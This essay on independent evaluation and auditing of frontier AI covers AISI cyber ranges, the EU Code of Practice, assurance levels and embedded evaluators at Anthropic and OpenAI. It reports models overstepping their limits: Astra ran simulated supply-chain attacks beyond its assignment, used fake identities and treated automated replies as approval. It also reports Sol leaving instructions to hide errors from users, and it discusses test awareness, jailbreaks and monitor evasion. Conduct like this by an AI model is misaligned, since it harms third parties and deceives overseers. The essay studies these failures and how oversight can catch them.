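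The testers compare the score with a capability threshold. AISI wants to define in advance which results would exceed the threshold, since otherwise a developer that dislikes a result can decide afterwards that it fell below. If the tasks are so easy that every recent model gets nearly full marks, testers can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. AISI's main test suite had almost reached this point by May 2026.

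Finally, the testers report what they did and what they found. Developers' own reports have left out much of this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked several against STREAM, a list of details that a report on chemical and biological tests should include. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. Outside testers can publish the missing details if their agreement with the developer allows it.

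### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Evaluators test three different things, and each needs its own set-up.

| What they test | What they want to find out | Usual set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What could the model do for a determined user? | Safeguards off, clear instructions to attempt the task, generous budget |
| Behaviour | What does the model do when nobody has asked it to cause harm? | A realistic task with an opportunity to break the rules |
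| Safeguards | Can somebody get past the protections? | Safeguards on, with testers attacking them |

Readers can easily confuse tests of a model's capabilities, safeguards and behaviour. A test in which a model breaks into a simulated network with its safeguards off doesn't show that a member of the public could do the same with the released version. But someone who stole the model's weights might be able to remove the safeguards, so the result still matters for how the developer protects the weights. The model's behaviour matters even if every user is honest, because the model itself may take a harmful shortcut.

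Safeguard tests can measure progress as well as expose failure. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from Britain's technology department (DSIT) about two years of tests, says that AISI could bypass the protections of every system it tested. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That delay may deter casual criminals, though it is not much of an obstacle to patient ones.

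A developer may also change the safeguards after the test. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's cyber protections before launch, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify that the final version worked.

### AISI's network ranges

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving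 at that limit.

Mythos Preview could not finish a range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

A month later, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could explain much of the increase on The Last Ones, but the Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. A test of one version can therefore soon be out of date, even though the model's name hasn't changed.

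Neither range had active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once given network access. AISI promised to build harder ranges.

AISI reported results from one of these, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. Nobody had planted a route to the goal, and the network had automated defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the models researching the systems, testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The Zero Energy run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

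| Reported | Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
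| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An expert who had days to do the work would charge far more, so the low cost may worry defenders as much as the success rate.

The December result has its own weaknesses. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's security features, and no security team was watching. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said that the simulated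 network may be more secure than many real ones.

Even with these allowances, the capability tests show a large change in eight months. In April, one model sometimes got through a network with planted weaknesses. By December, two models reliably got through a harder network with no planted weaknesses. An audit of a developer's procedures could not have produced this information.

### What GPT-6 Astra did without being asked

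AISI's September 2026 evaluation of GPT-6 Astra tested whether the model would go outside its assignment to carry out a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. The testers used an isolated simulation and switched off Astra's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous activity). According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, they also gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts.

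Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra sometimes used fake identities to deceive the software's developers. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

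Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The testers had removed a safeguard and built a situation that invited the behaviour, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. Astra may also have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The comparison with the older models is more informative. It suggests that a newer model can be more willing to overstep in a given situation, as well as better at it.

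OpenAI, by contrast, reported that in its own tests Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives figures from a different simulation that fit this claim, with 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. Both findings can be true if Astra breaks fewer rules across a broad mix of tasks but is more prone to one severe kind of violation under particular conditions. A reader who saw only the overall comparison would not have learned about this possible weakness.

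This seems to me the best argument for letting outsiders design their own tests, rather than only repeat the developer's.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report that accompanies the model's release, OpenAI added the related caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI's method has a similar limit. Its testers can use earlier incidents to look for known kinds of failure, but AISI regards finding new kinds as an urgent and unsolved problem.

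Tests like these can also do damage. Help Net Security reports that Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations because someone had left a third party's test environment connected to the internet. In 2026, agents in a routine AISI cyber evaluation took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A compliance auditor who reads minutes does not run this risk, so the case for outside testing has to include the cost of secure test environments.

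### How a result feeds a framework

Astra's Critical rating shows how a capability result determines which safeguards are required. OpenAI based the rating on its own investigation, in which the model combined several flaws to gain full control of a hardened operating system, among other things. OpenAI then needed safeguards against people using Astra for serious attacks and against Astra taking unauthorised actions by itself.

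Outside results have since supported that classification. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in the firm's main test suite, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report, says that AISI sees the models' behaviour in Zero Energy as support for OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. That behaviour is not conclusive, since OpenAI's definition of Critical involves many well-protected systems and Zero Energy is one small network.

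Outside evaluators can refute a developer's claim that a model is below a capability threshold more easily than they can confirm it, so their results are more valuable when they contradict the developer. Suppose a company rates its model below Critical, so that weaker safeguards apply, and AISI then finds that the model solves Zero Energy every time. The company would have trouble disputing that the model has this ability, because the model has demonstrated it. If the model had failed, that would be weaker evidence that the company's rating was right, since the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability.

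An AISI finding that contradicts a developer's classification of its model has an effect only if somebody acts on it, and AISI cannot order the developer to reclassify the model. The developer can accept the finding, dispute it or ignore it, although ignoring a published finding from a government body would be embarrassing.

### What developers use outside testers for

The companies themselves describe outside testing in more modest terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) divides the work into three functions.

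Confirmation means that outsiders check the developer's own assessment. They may rerun the developer's tests, review whether the tests measure the right thing, or check the reasoning that led from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe. Rerunning a test can expose a scoring error or show that a small change in wording alters the result. But to rerun a test, outsiders need almost the same version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring guides, which are often hard to get. If they review only documents, they can miss mistakes in how the developer ran the tests.

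To test robustness, outside evaluators use their own methods or attack the safeguards. AISI, for example, has simulated supply-chain attacks. Confidence grows when several groups reach the same conclusion by different methods. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the quality of outside methods varies, that few people know both AI testing and a field such as biosecurity, and that attackers may find the worst weaknesses only after release.

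Supplementation means the developer brings in expertise it lacks, for instance by having biologists help design its internal tests. This can make those tests much better, but nobody outside the company has checked its claims.

The Forum holds that outside assessment complements internal work and does not replace it. Internal teams should surely do most of the testing, since they know their systems best and can test throughout development. The Forum's position is weaker where it lets developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they look. It suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a critical threshold, with robustness work added as the model gets closer. A developer that has underestimated how close its model is to the threshold would then choose the lighter check, which is less likely to reveal the mistake.

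### The EU Code of Practice

European rules take some of this choice away from developers. The EU's AI Act is binding and requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. The Act leaves open who does the testing, although NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that it recommends outside evaluators. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter is more specific, and *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that the Code specifies when independent assessment is required.

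Under that chapter, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model whose level of that risk is already acceptable.
- The company looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

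Both exceptions are reasonable, but the developer is the first to judge whether they apply. The developer compares the new model with the old one, so if its internal test is wrong, it could skip the outside test that would have exposed the mistake. The second exception could become common if qualified evaluators remain scarce.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

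The Commission enforces the Act, not the Code. A signatory that skips an outside evaluation without a valid exception can no longer use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but the Commission would still need to find a breach of the Act before fining it. A company that never signed can try to show compliance in some other way. When the Commission is worried about a model, its power to order a test may therefore be more useful than the Code's requirement.

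### Promises a test cannot check

One objection to relying on evaluations is that testing a model does not show whether the company keeps its other promises, such as guarding the model's weights or reading the monitoring alerts.

Defenders of evaluations can answer that some of these promises depend on facts that outsiders can test. A promise to contain a model is worth little if the model can escape, and AISI's SandboxEscapeBench benchmark measures whether AI agents can do so. AISI testers have also attacked the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models. Such tests show whether a safeguard would catch a misbehaving model, which an auditor cannot learn just by confirming that the monitor was switched on.

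Supporters of independent evaluations can also argue that measurement should come before audits. An audit relies on someone's measurement of the model, and a missed safety meeting matters little if the model cannot do serious harm.

These replies establish that a compliance audit needs good test results behind it, but they don't make the audit unnecessary. Testers can show that a monitor works on the day they attack it, but the company may switch it off the following week to save money. The second reply also gets weaker as models improve. Astra is already known to be dangerous without its safeguards, so no further test is needed to show that. For a model like Astra, the safeguards must withstand attacks and the company must keep them running. Without access to the company's daily operations, outside testers can check only whether the safeguards withstand attacks.

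## The case for audits that include testing from inside the company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to combine compliance checks with testing, because compliance checks alone can't show whether a safeguard works, and an outside tester can't tell whether the company keeps it switched on. The auditors would use confidential material that an ordinary tester never sees.

Some failures come to light only when someone both tests the model and audits the developer's compliance. Suppose a developer tests one version of a model, adjusts it and releases the adjusted version. An outside tester who received the first version can report accurate results for it, and a compliance auditor can find complete paperwork for a test that took place before the release. Neither learns that the public is using an untested model. Finding that out requires comparing the tested model with the released one, which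 Brundage and colleagues include in their second level of audit.

### Auditing the whole company

The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, for instance to carry out cyberattacks; model behavior that the developer didn't intend; theft of the model or its users' data; and harm that emerges from how people live with AI, such as addiction to it. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the last kind. The proposal mostly concerns developers that keep their model weights private.

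Brundage and colleagues want auditors to reach conclusions about the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one:

- The auditor examines the flagship product, while an internal research model with wider permissions is more dangerous.
- The company changes something around the model after the audit. It might loosen a filter or give the model a new tool.
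- Each part is safe by itself but the combination isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as an agent that strings together many actions.
- The company protects its public product well and leaves its weights exposed to theft.

The Hugging Face attack fits the first pattern because the agents ran on experimental models that an audit of OpenAI's public products could easily have missed.

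To avoid these errors, auditors would examine the company's models and their safeguards, its governance, and its computing hardware. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computation, so a gap in the company's records of how it used its hardware could point to a model it hasn't disclosed. Auditors would examine governance partly to judge how far to trust everything else, since a risk assessment is less reliable if the person who wrote it stood to gain from an early launch.

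Testing from inside the company requires deep access, which companies have good reason to fear. To limit the risk, the auditor might work on the company's premises, on a laptop that the company monitors. But the auditor needs to run tests in a closed environment that the company can't monitor, because a developer that sees the questions can prepare its next model for them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

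If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is withholding, much as financial auditors qualify their opinion when a client won't produce its records. Auditors should also disclose their financial ties, choose their own measures, let the company correct factual errors but not change conclusions, and state in a standard report how much confidence their findings deserve. They should also say what would make a finding no longer valid.

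Homewood, who led the work on compliance reviews, is among the co-authors of this proposal, so at least one advocate of compliance audits apparently sees them as part of something larger. Other co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably carry out some of these audits and so have an interest in companies commissioning them. (Not every co-author endorses every claim.)

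### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues think audits can vary in depth. Their four AI Assurance Levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
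| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | That the areas sampled are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has found a way to cheat that the designers never imagined | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

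The costs are very loose estimates, and the last two dates assume that somebody soon invests heavily in the missing methods.

To see what an auditor gains at each level, suppose a developer claims that its new model can't help with novel cyberattacks, that its staff followed the release procedure, and that it hasn't trained a more dangerous model in private.

At AAL-1, the auditor queries several versions of the model over the internet and can switch off the filters. She sees the model's written reasoning, an overview of the safeguards, an organisation chart and a few internal documents, and she interviews key staff. She can then run her own tests for dangerous abilities. She might conclude that in three weeks she found no evidence that the model reliably assists with novel cyberattacks.

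That supports the first claim, but only weakly, since she could miss an ability that appears only with skilled elicitation. For the second claim, she can notice a glaring conflict between the company's policies and its documents, but not a procedure that staff quietly ignore. For the third, she has only the company's word. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields wouldn't call this an audit.

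At AAL-2, the auditor now gets grey-box access, a partial view of the model's inner workings. She also gets samples of training and testing logs, the company's safety cases, reports of earlier incidents, and records of governance decisions and of how the company allocated its computing power. She interviews people in safety, security, policy and product teams. She attacks the model at length with its safeguards removed and looks for signs that it is deliberately underperforming on tests.

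The auditor also reruns a sample of the company's own tests, and is likely to notice if the company published only its favourable results. She can check whether staff followed the release procedure for this model by comparing the procedure with the records and with what staff tell her. She still can't verify the third claim, because a company determined to hide a training run could leave it out of the records she samples.

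At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope unless someone shows a reason to exclude it. The auditors have white-box access, so they can inspect every model's internals. They may examine any system or decision and interview anyone relevant, and they watch major decisions as the company makes them. Automated monitoring alerts them to important changes, which automatically weaken their certification.

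At AAL-3, auditors can finally check the third claim, because they can account for the company's computing power and would expect to notice a large undisclosed training run. Someone who tampered with the monitoring or the hardware could still fool them, so a reader who thinks the company would exploit any gap would not rely on AAL-3 where the stakes are very high.

At **AAL-4**, the auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues take this standard from arms control, where each side has to expect the other to break the agreement if it can. Several teams with no shared dependencies check the company separately, aiming to catch even a fairly small secret training run. They make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, use hardware that can prove what it has been running, and pay whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power. Governments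 would probably have to take part, and these audits could be used to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

The current recommendation is that every frontier developer should have AAL-1 audits and the most advanced should aim for AAL-2 soon. "Most advanced" could mean companies that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best available. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

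AAL-1 offers rather little assurance to people who distrust self-reporting. The auditor tests the model herself but largely accepts the company's account of its own conduct, so the compliance half of the audit is weak. AAL-2 is the first level at which she relies mainly on evidence she has gathered directly. The case for combining model testing with compliance checks therefore depends on companies reaching AAL-2, which costs more and needs methods that were still unfinished when the proposal came out.

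The levels also increase the depth and breadth of an audit together, but real arrangements may not follow that order. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will be entitled to all the documents they reasonably need, which resembles AAL-2, but they won't have to test any models.

### One team or two

Shlegeris argues in *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that generating facts and analysing evidence need different skills and perhaps different organisations. This objection applies directly to this scheme.

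The scheme can accommodate most of this. At AAL-2, a lead auditor coordinates specialist subcontractors and takes responsibility for the result, so one firm could attack the network, another could test the model, and the lead could weigh their findings. But information may get lost between them. In the case of the swapped model, the testers' results are true and the analyst's reasoning from them may be valid, but the conclusion is wrong because nobody asked which version the testers had. Separate bodies could avoid this if the analyst could order a new test or demand another log. An analyst who can only read what she is given has much the same problem as the outside readers she is supposed to reassure.

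If Shlegeris is also right that the company will generate most of the important facts itself, outsiders are most likely to catch an error if they see those facts before anyone has selected and summarised them. This is one reason to put evaluators inside the company.

### Amodei's pledge

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not its rivals followed. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models (whether they pursue what their developers intend). They would examine the training process as well as the finished model.

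A compliance auditor does the first of those jobs and an independent evaluator does the last, so the pledge combines the two kinds of check, much as Brundage and colleagues do. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei expects embedded evaluators to see "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

In the essay, Amodei mainly argues that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up. A company that slows down will want to know that its competitors have done the same. This gives him another reason to want evaluators inside each company, since he sees them as the key to verifying a slowdown. He cites banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors among a bank's employees. The comparison is imperfect because those supervisors answer to a regulator,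 while Anthropic chose its own evaluators.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) named five principles for legislation. He listed "testing and auditing" and "embedded evaluators" separately, so he apparently wants embedded evaluators in addition to ordinary audits.

### Why testers want to be inside

The technical case for deep access starts from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research warns that a model which can both deceive people and recognise a test could appear harmless to evaluators and behave differently once deployed. A good test result would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves in use. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, so Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access.

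Evidence from training can help show how a bad habit began. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions a case that OpenAI published itself. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Someone who saw only the finished model's answers could have missed this.

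Companies are reluctant to publish details of their training because competitors would read them. Apollo Research proposes that an outsider read the sensitive material and report only the conclusion. It accepts that developers know their own training runs better than any outsider can. But detecting scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, requires different skills from building models, and an outside group could develop those skills once and use them at several companies. Apollo says this works only if such reviews become normal across the industry. Apollo stands to gain from the proposal because it would be one of the groups doing the reviews, but evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested, is a problem regardless.

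These arguments support giving evaluators access to checkpoints, training data and model internals, but a developer could provide that access in a secure room elsewhere. The case for employee-like access is that evaluators often don't know in advance what to ask for. An employee who notices something odd in a log can look up the code and ask the person who wrote it, while a visitor with an agreed list of files has to guess that another file exists and then negotiate for it. METR, as quoted by Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), said in October that outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Working alongside employees helps for the same reason, because they "tell you what you're missing," as Von Arx told Boise State Public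 Radio.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its first full arrangement on 15 October 2026, after difficult negotiations. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

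Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Those in the third also get employee-like access, and their publication rights are similar to those of the second tier.

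METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices.

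SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may later give it more access and more freedom to publish. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is due to evaluate models, attack them and assess whether they behave as intended. Its partnership was also at an early stage in October, and it had less access than METR.

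Six people is a small team for a company of this size. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners. He added that employee-level access gives the team as many documents as an employee gets, and he expects some to go unread. Krell draws on his experience of other security audits and offers no evidence about METR's work, but his comparison of team sizes is reasonable because Anthropic itself compares the arrangement to bank supervision.

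### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. In a post quoted in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, he praised the idea of independent evaluators with "employee-like access" and promised that OpenAI would follow suit. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe a separate job for each:

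- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.) The two have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitors.
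- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse them during training and help OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs in the later stages of training.

Apollo's task is the most precisely defined. It will examine four claims: that training gave models no incentive for subversion, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The third and fourth claims are backups that matter most if the first two are false.

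Apollo at OpenAI and METR at Anthropic both have teams of six, which makes their terms easy to compare.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's models, risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods, over four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models and checkpoints, with relevant code, training data, test results and monitoring records; OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
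| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest others |
| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions; information from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories; METR may dispute a redaction in public | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |

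The biggest difference is scope. METR can investigate an incident at Anthropic that no one had planned to examine when the work began. Apollo can examine its four claims in depth, but it isn't responsible for problems outside them, and there may be no one who is.

OpenAI gives METR more freedom than Apollo in one respect, because METR sets its own priorities within the training run it is studying. But METR is studying only one run, so it could do excellent work and still miss a worse model produced by a smaller run. This is the first abstraction error on Brundage and colleagues' list.

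Neither arrangement matches a single AAL level exactly. METR's position at Anthropic looks most like AAL-2. Its breadth partly resembles AAL-3, but METR can't see everything, and six people can't watch every major decision. Apollo's access to training records and checkpoints goes well beyond AAL-1, but its conclusions will cover too little of OpenAI to support the judgement about wider company practices that AAL-2 involves.

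### The evaluators' minimum conditions

Six days after the two pledges, evaluators and academics set out what they thought a credible programme would need. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions, covering independence, a range of viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access. The letter has more than a hundred signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Brundage, and people who work at METR and Transluce. They signed in a personal capacity.

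**Access** separates the two programmes most clearly. The signatories want evaluators to see whatever the company's own highly privileged employees can see, except for sensitive data that belongs to customers or other third parties. They also want candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. METR comes close to this at Anthropic. However, Anthropic also withholds legally privileged material and its model architecture, which are its own secrets and fall outside that exception. (The condition might still hold if Anthropic's senior risk assessors can't see them either.)

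OpenAI is much further from this kind of audit. It limits Apollo to particular claims, models and staff, and limits Transluce to material and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can often approve or reject individual members of an assessor's team.

On transparency, the signatories accept redactions that protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, provided the redaction process has a time limit. METR's terms at Anthropic are broadly similar. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic may redact. Separately from the right to publish, the signatories also want evaluators to be able to communicate unfiltered with the company's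 board.

Apollo's terms meet part of this condition, since OpenAI can't suppress a finding for being embarrassing. The rule about staff is harder to reconcile with the condition. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in records it is allowed to see, or if OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. OpenAI may rarely refuse, because refusing would look bad, but it still has some control over evidence that only an insider would hear about.

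The **independence** condition requires evaluators to have editorial control, which Anthropic's first-tier evaluators lack because they need permission to publish. It also rules out evaluators that do other significant business with the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, so Faculty seems to fail this requirement. At OpenAI, Goodfire may publish what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It could make OpenAI's models safer without giving outsiders much evidence of whether they are safe.

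OpenAI does better on the range of viewpoints because it has brought in four organisations with different methods. But all four work on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so none does the job that SecureBio does at Anthropic. Protection from retaliation depends largely on who pays the evaluators, which is part of the wider question of their independence.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

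Altman had promised "employee-like access", but OpenAI describes its offer as access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Critics think the difference is large. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, had been its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's statement "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to drop quietly.

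Mowshowitz is more pleased with the programme, because he considers the assessors credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. He agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge, and he noticed that OpenAI linked it to the company's White House commitments without mentioning what Altman had said in September. He hopes it will lead to fuller access. OpenAI has acknowledged, in a footnote reported by Mother Jones, that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed.

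OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its defence that no standards exist yet is partly true. The AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier and pointed to AEF-1, a standard that some evaluators already use, but the forum's signatories also wrote that far more work was needed. Anthropic also says that standards for access and reporting remain unsettled, but it gave METR something close to employee access a month before OpenAI's announcement, so the lack of standards can't be the whole explanation.

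Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its key safety claims. If the aim is to test a claim already in writing, it is sensible to choose the access to fit that claim, and doing so exposes fewer secrets. Apollo may well learn more about subversion from four months with the right training records than from being free to look around the company's offices.

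But this assumes that OpenAI and its assessors already know which claims to test. It also leaves out the first job in Amodei's proposal, verifying that the company keeps its commitments. All four assessors are there to study models, or the tests and monitors that OpenAI applies to them, and none is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework. METR's arrangement at Anthropic covers both the company's practices and its models, so it is the closest either company has come to the combined audit that Brundage and colleagues describe.

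## Who should set the bar: licensed assessors, government or the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI picked their own embedded evaluators, just as they wrote their own safety frameworks. Hardly anyone in Washington still defends self-reporting alone. In September 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that both the large developers and the safety advocates support third-party auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

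Policymakers disagree over who should decide whether a developer's precautions are good enough. The leading House bill would give the job to private assessors who hold a government licence. Some lawmakers want a government agency to do it. The White House has so far left it to the companies.

### Two tiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill uses the same 10^26-operation threshold as the state laws to define frontier models, then classifies their developers by financial criteria.

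| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past 36 months | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| AI spending over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
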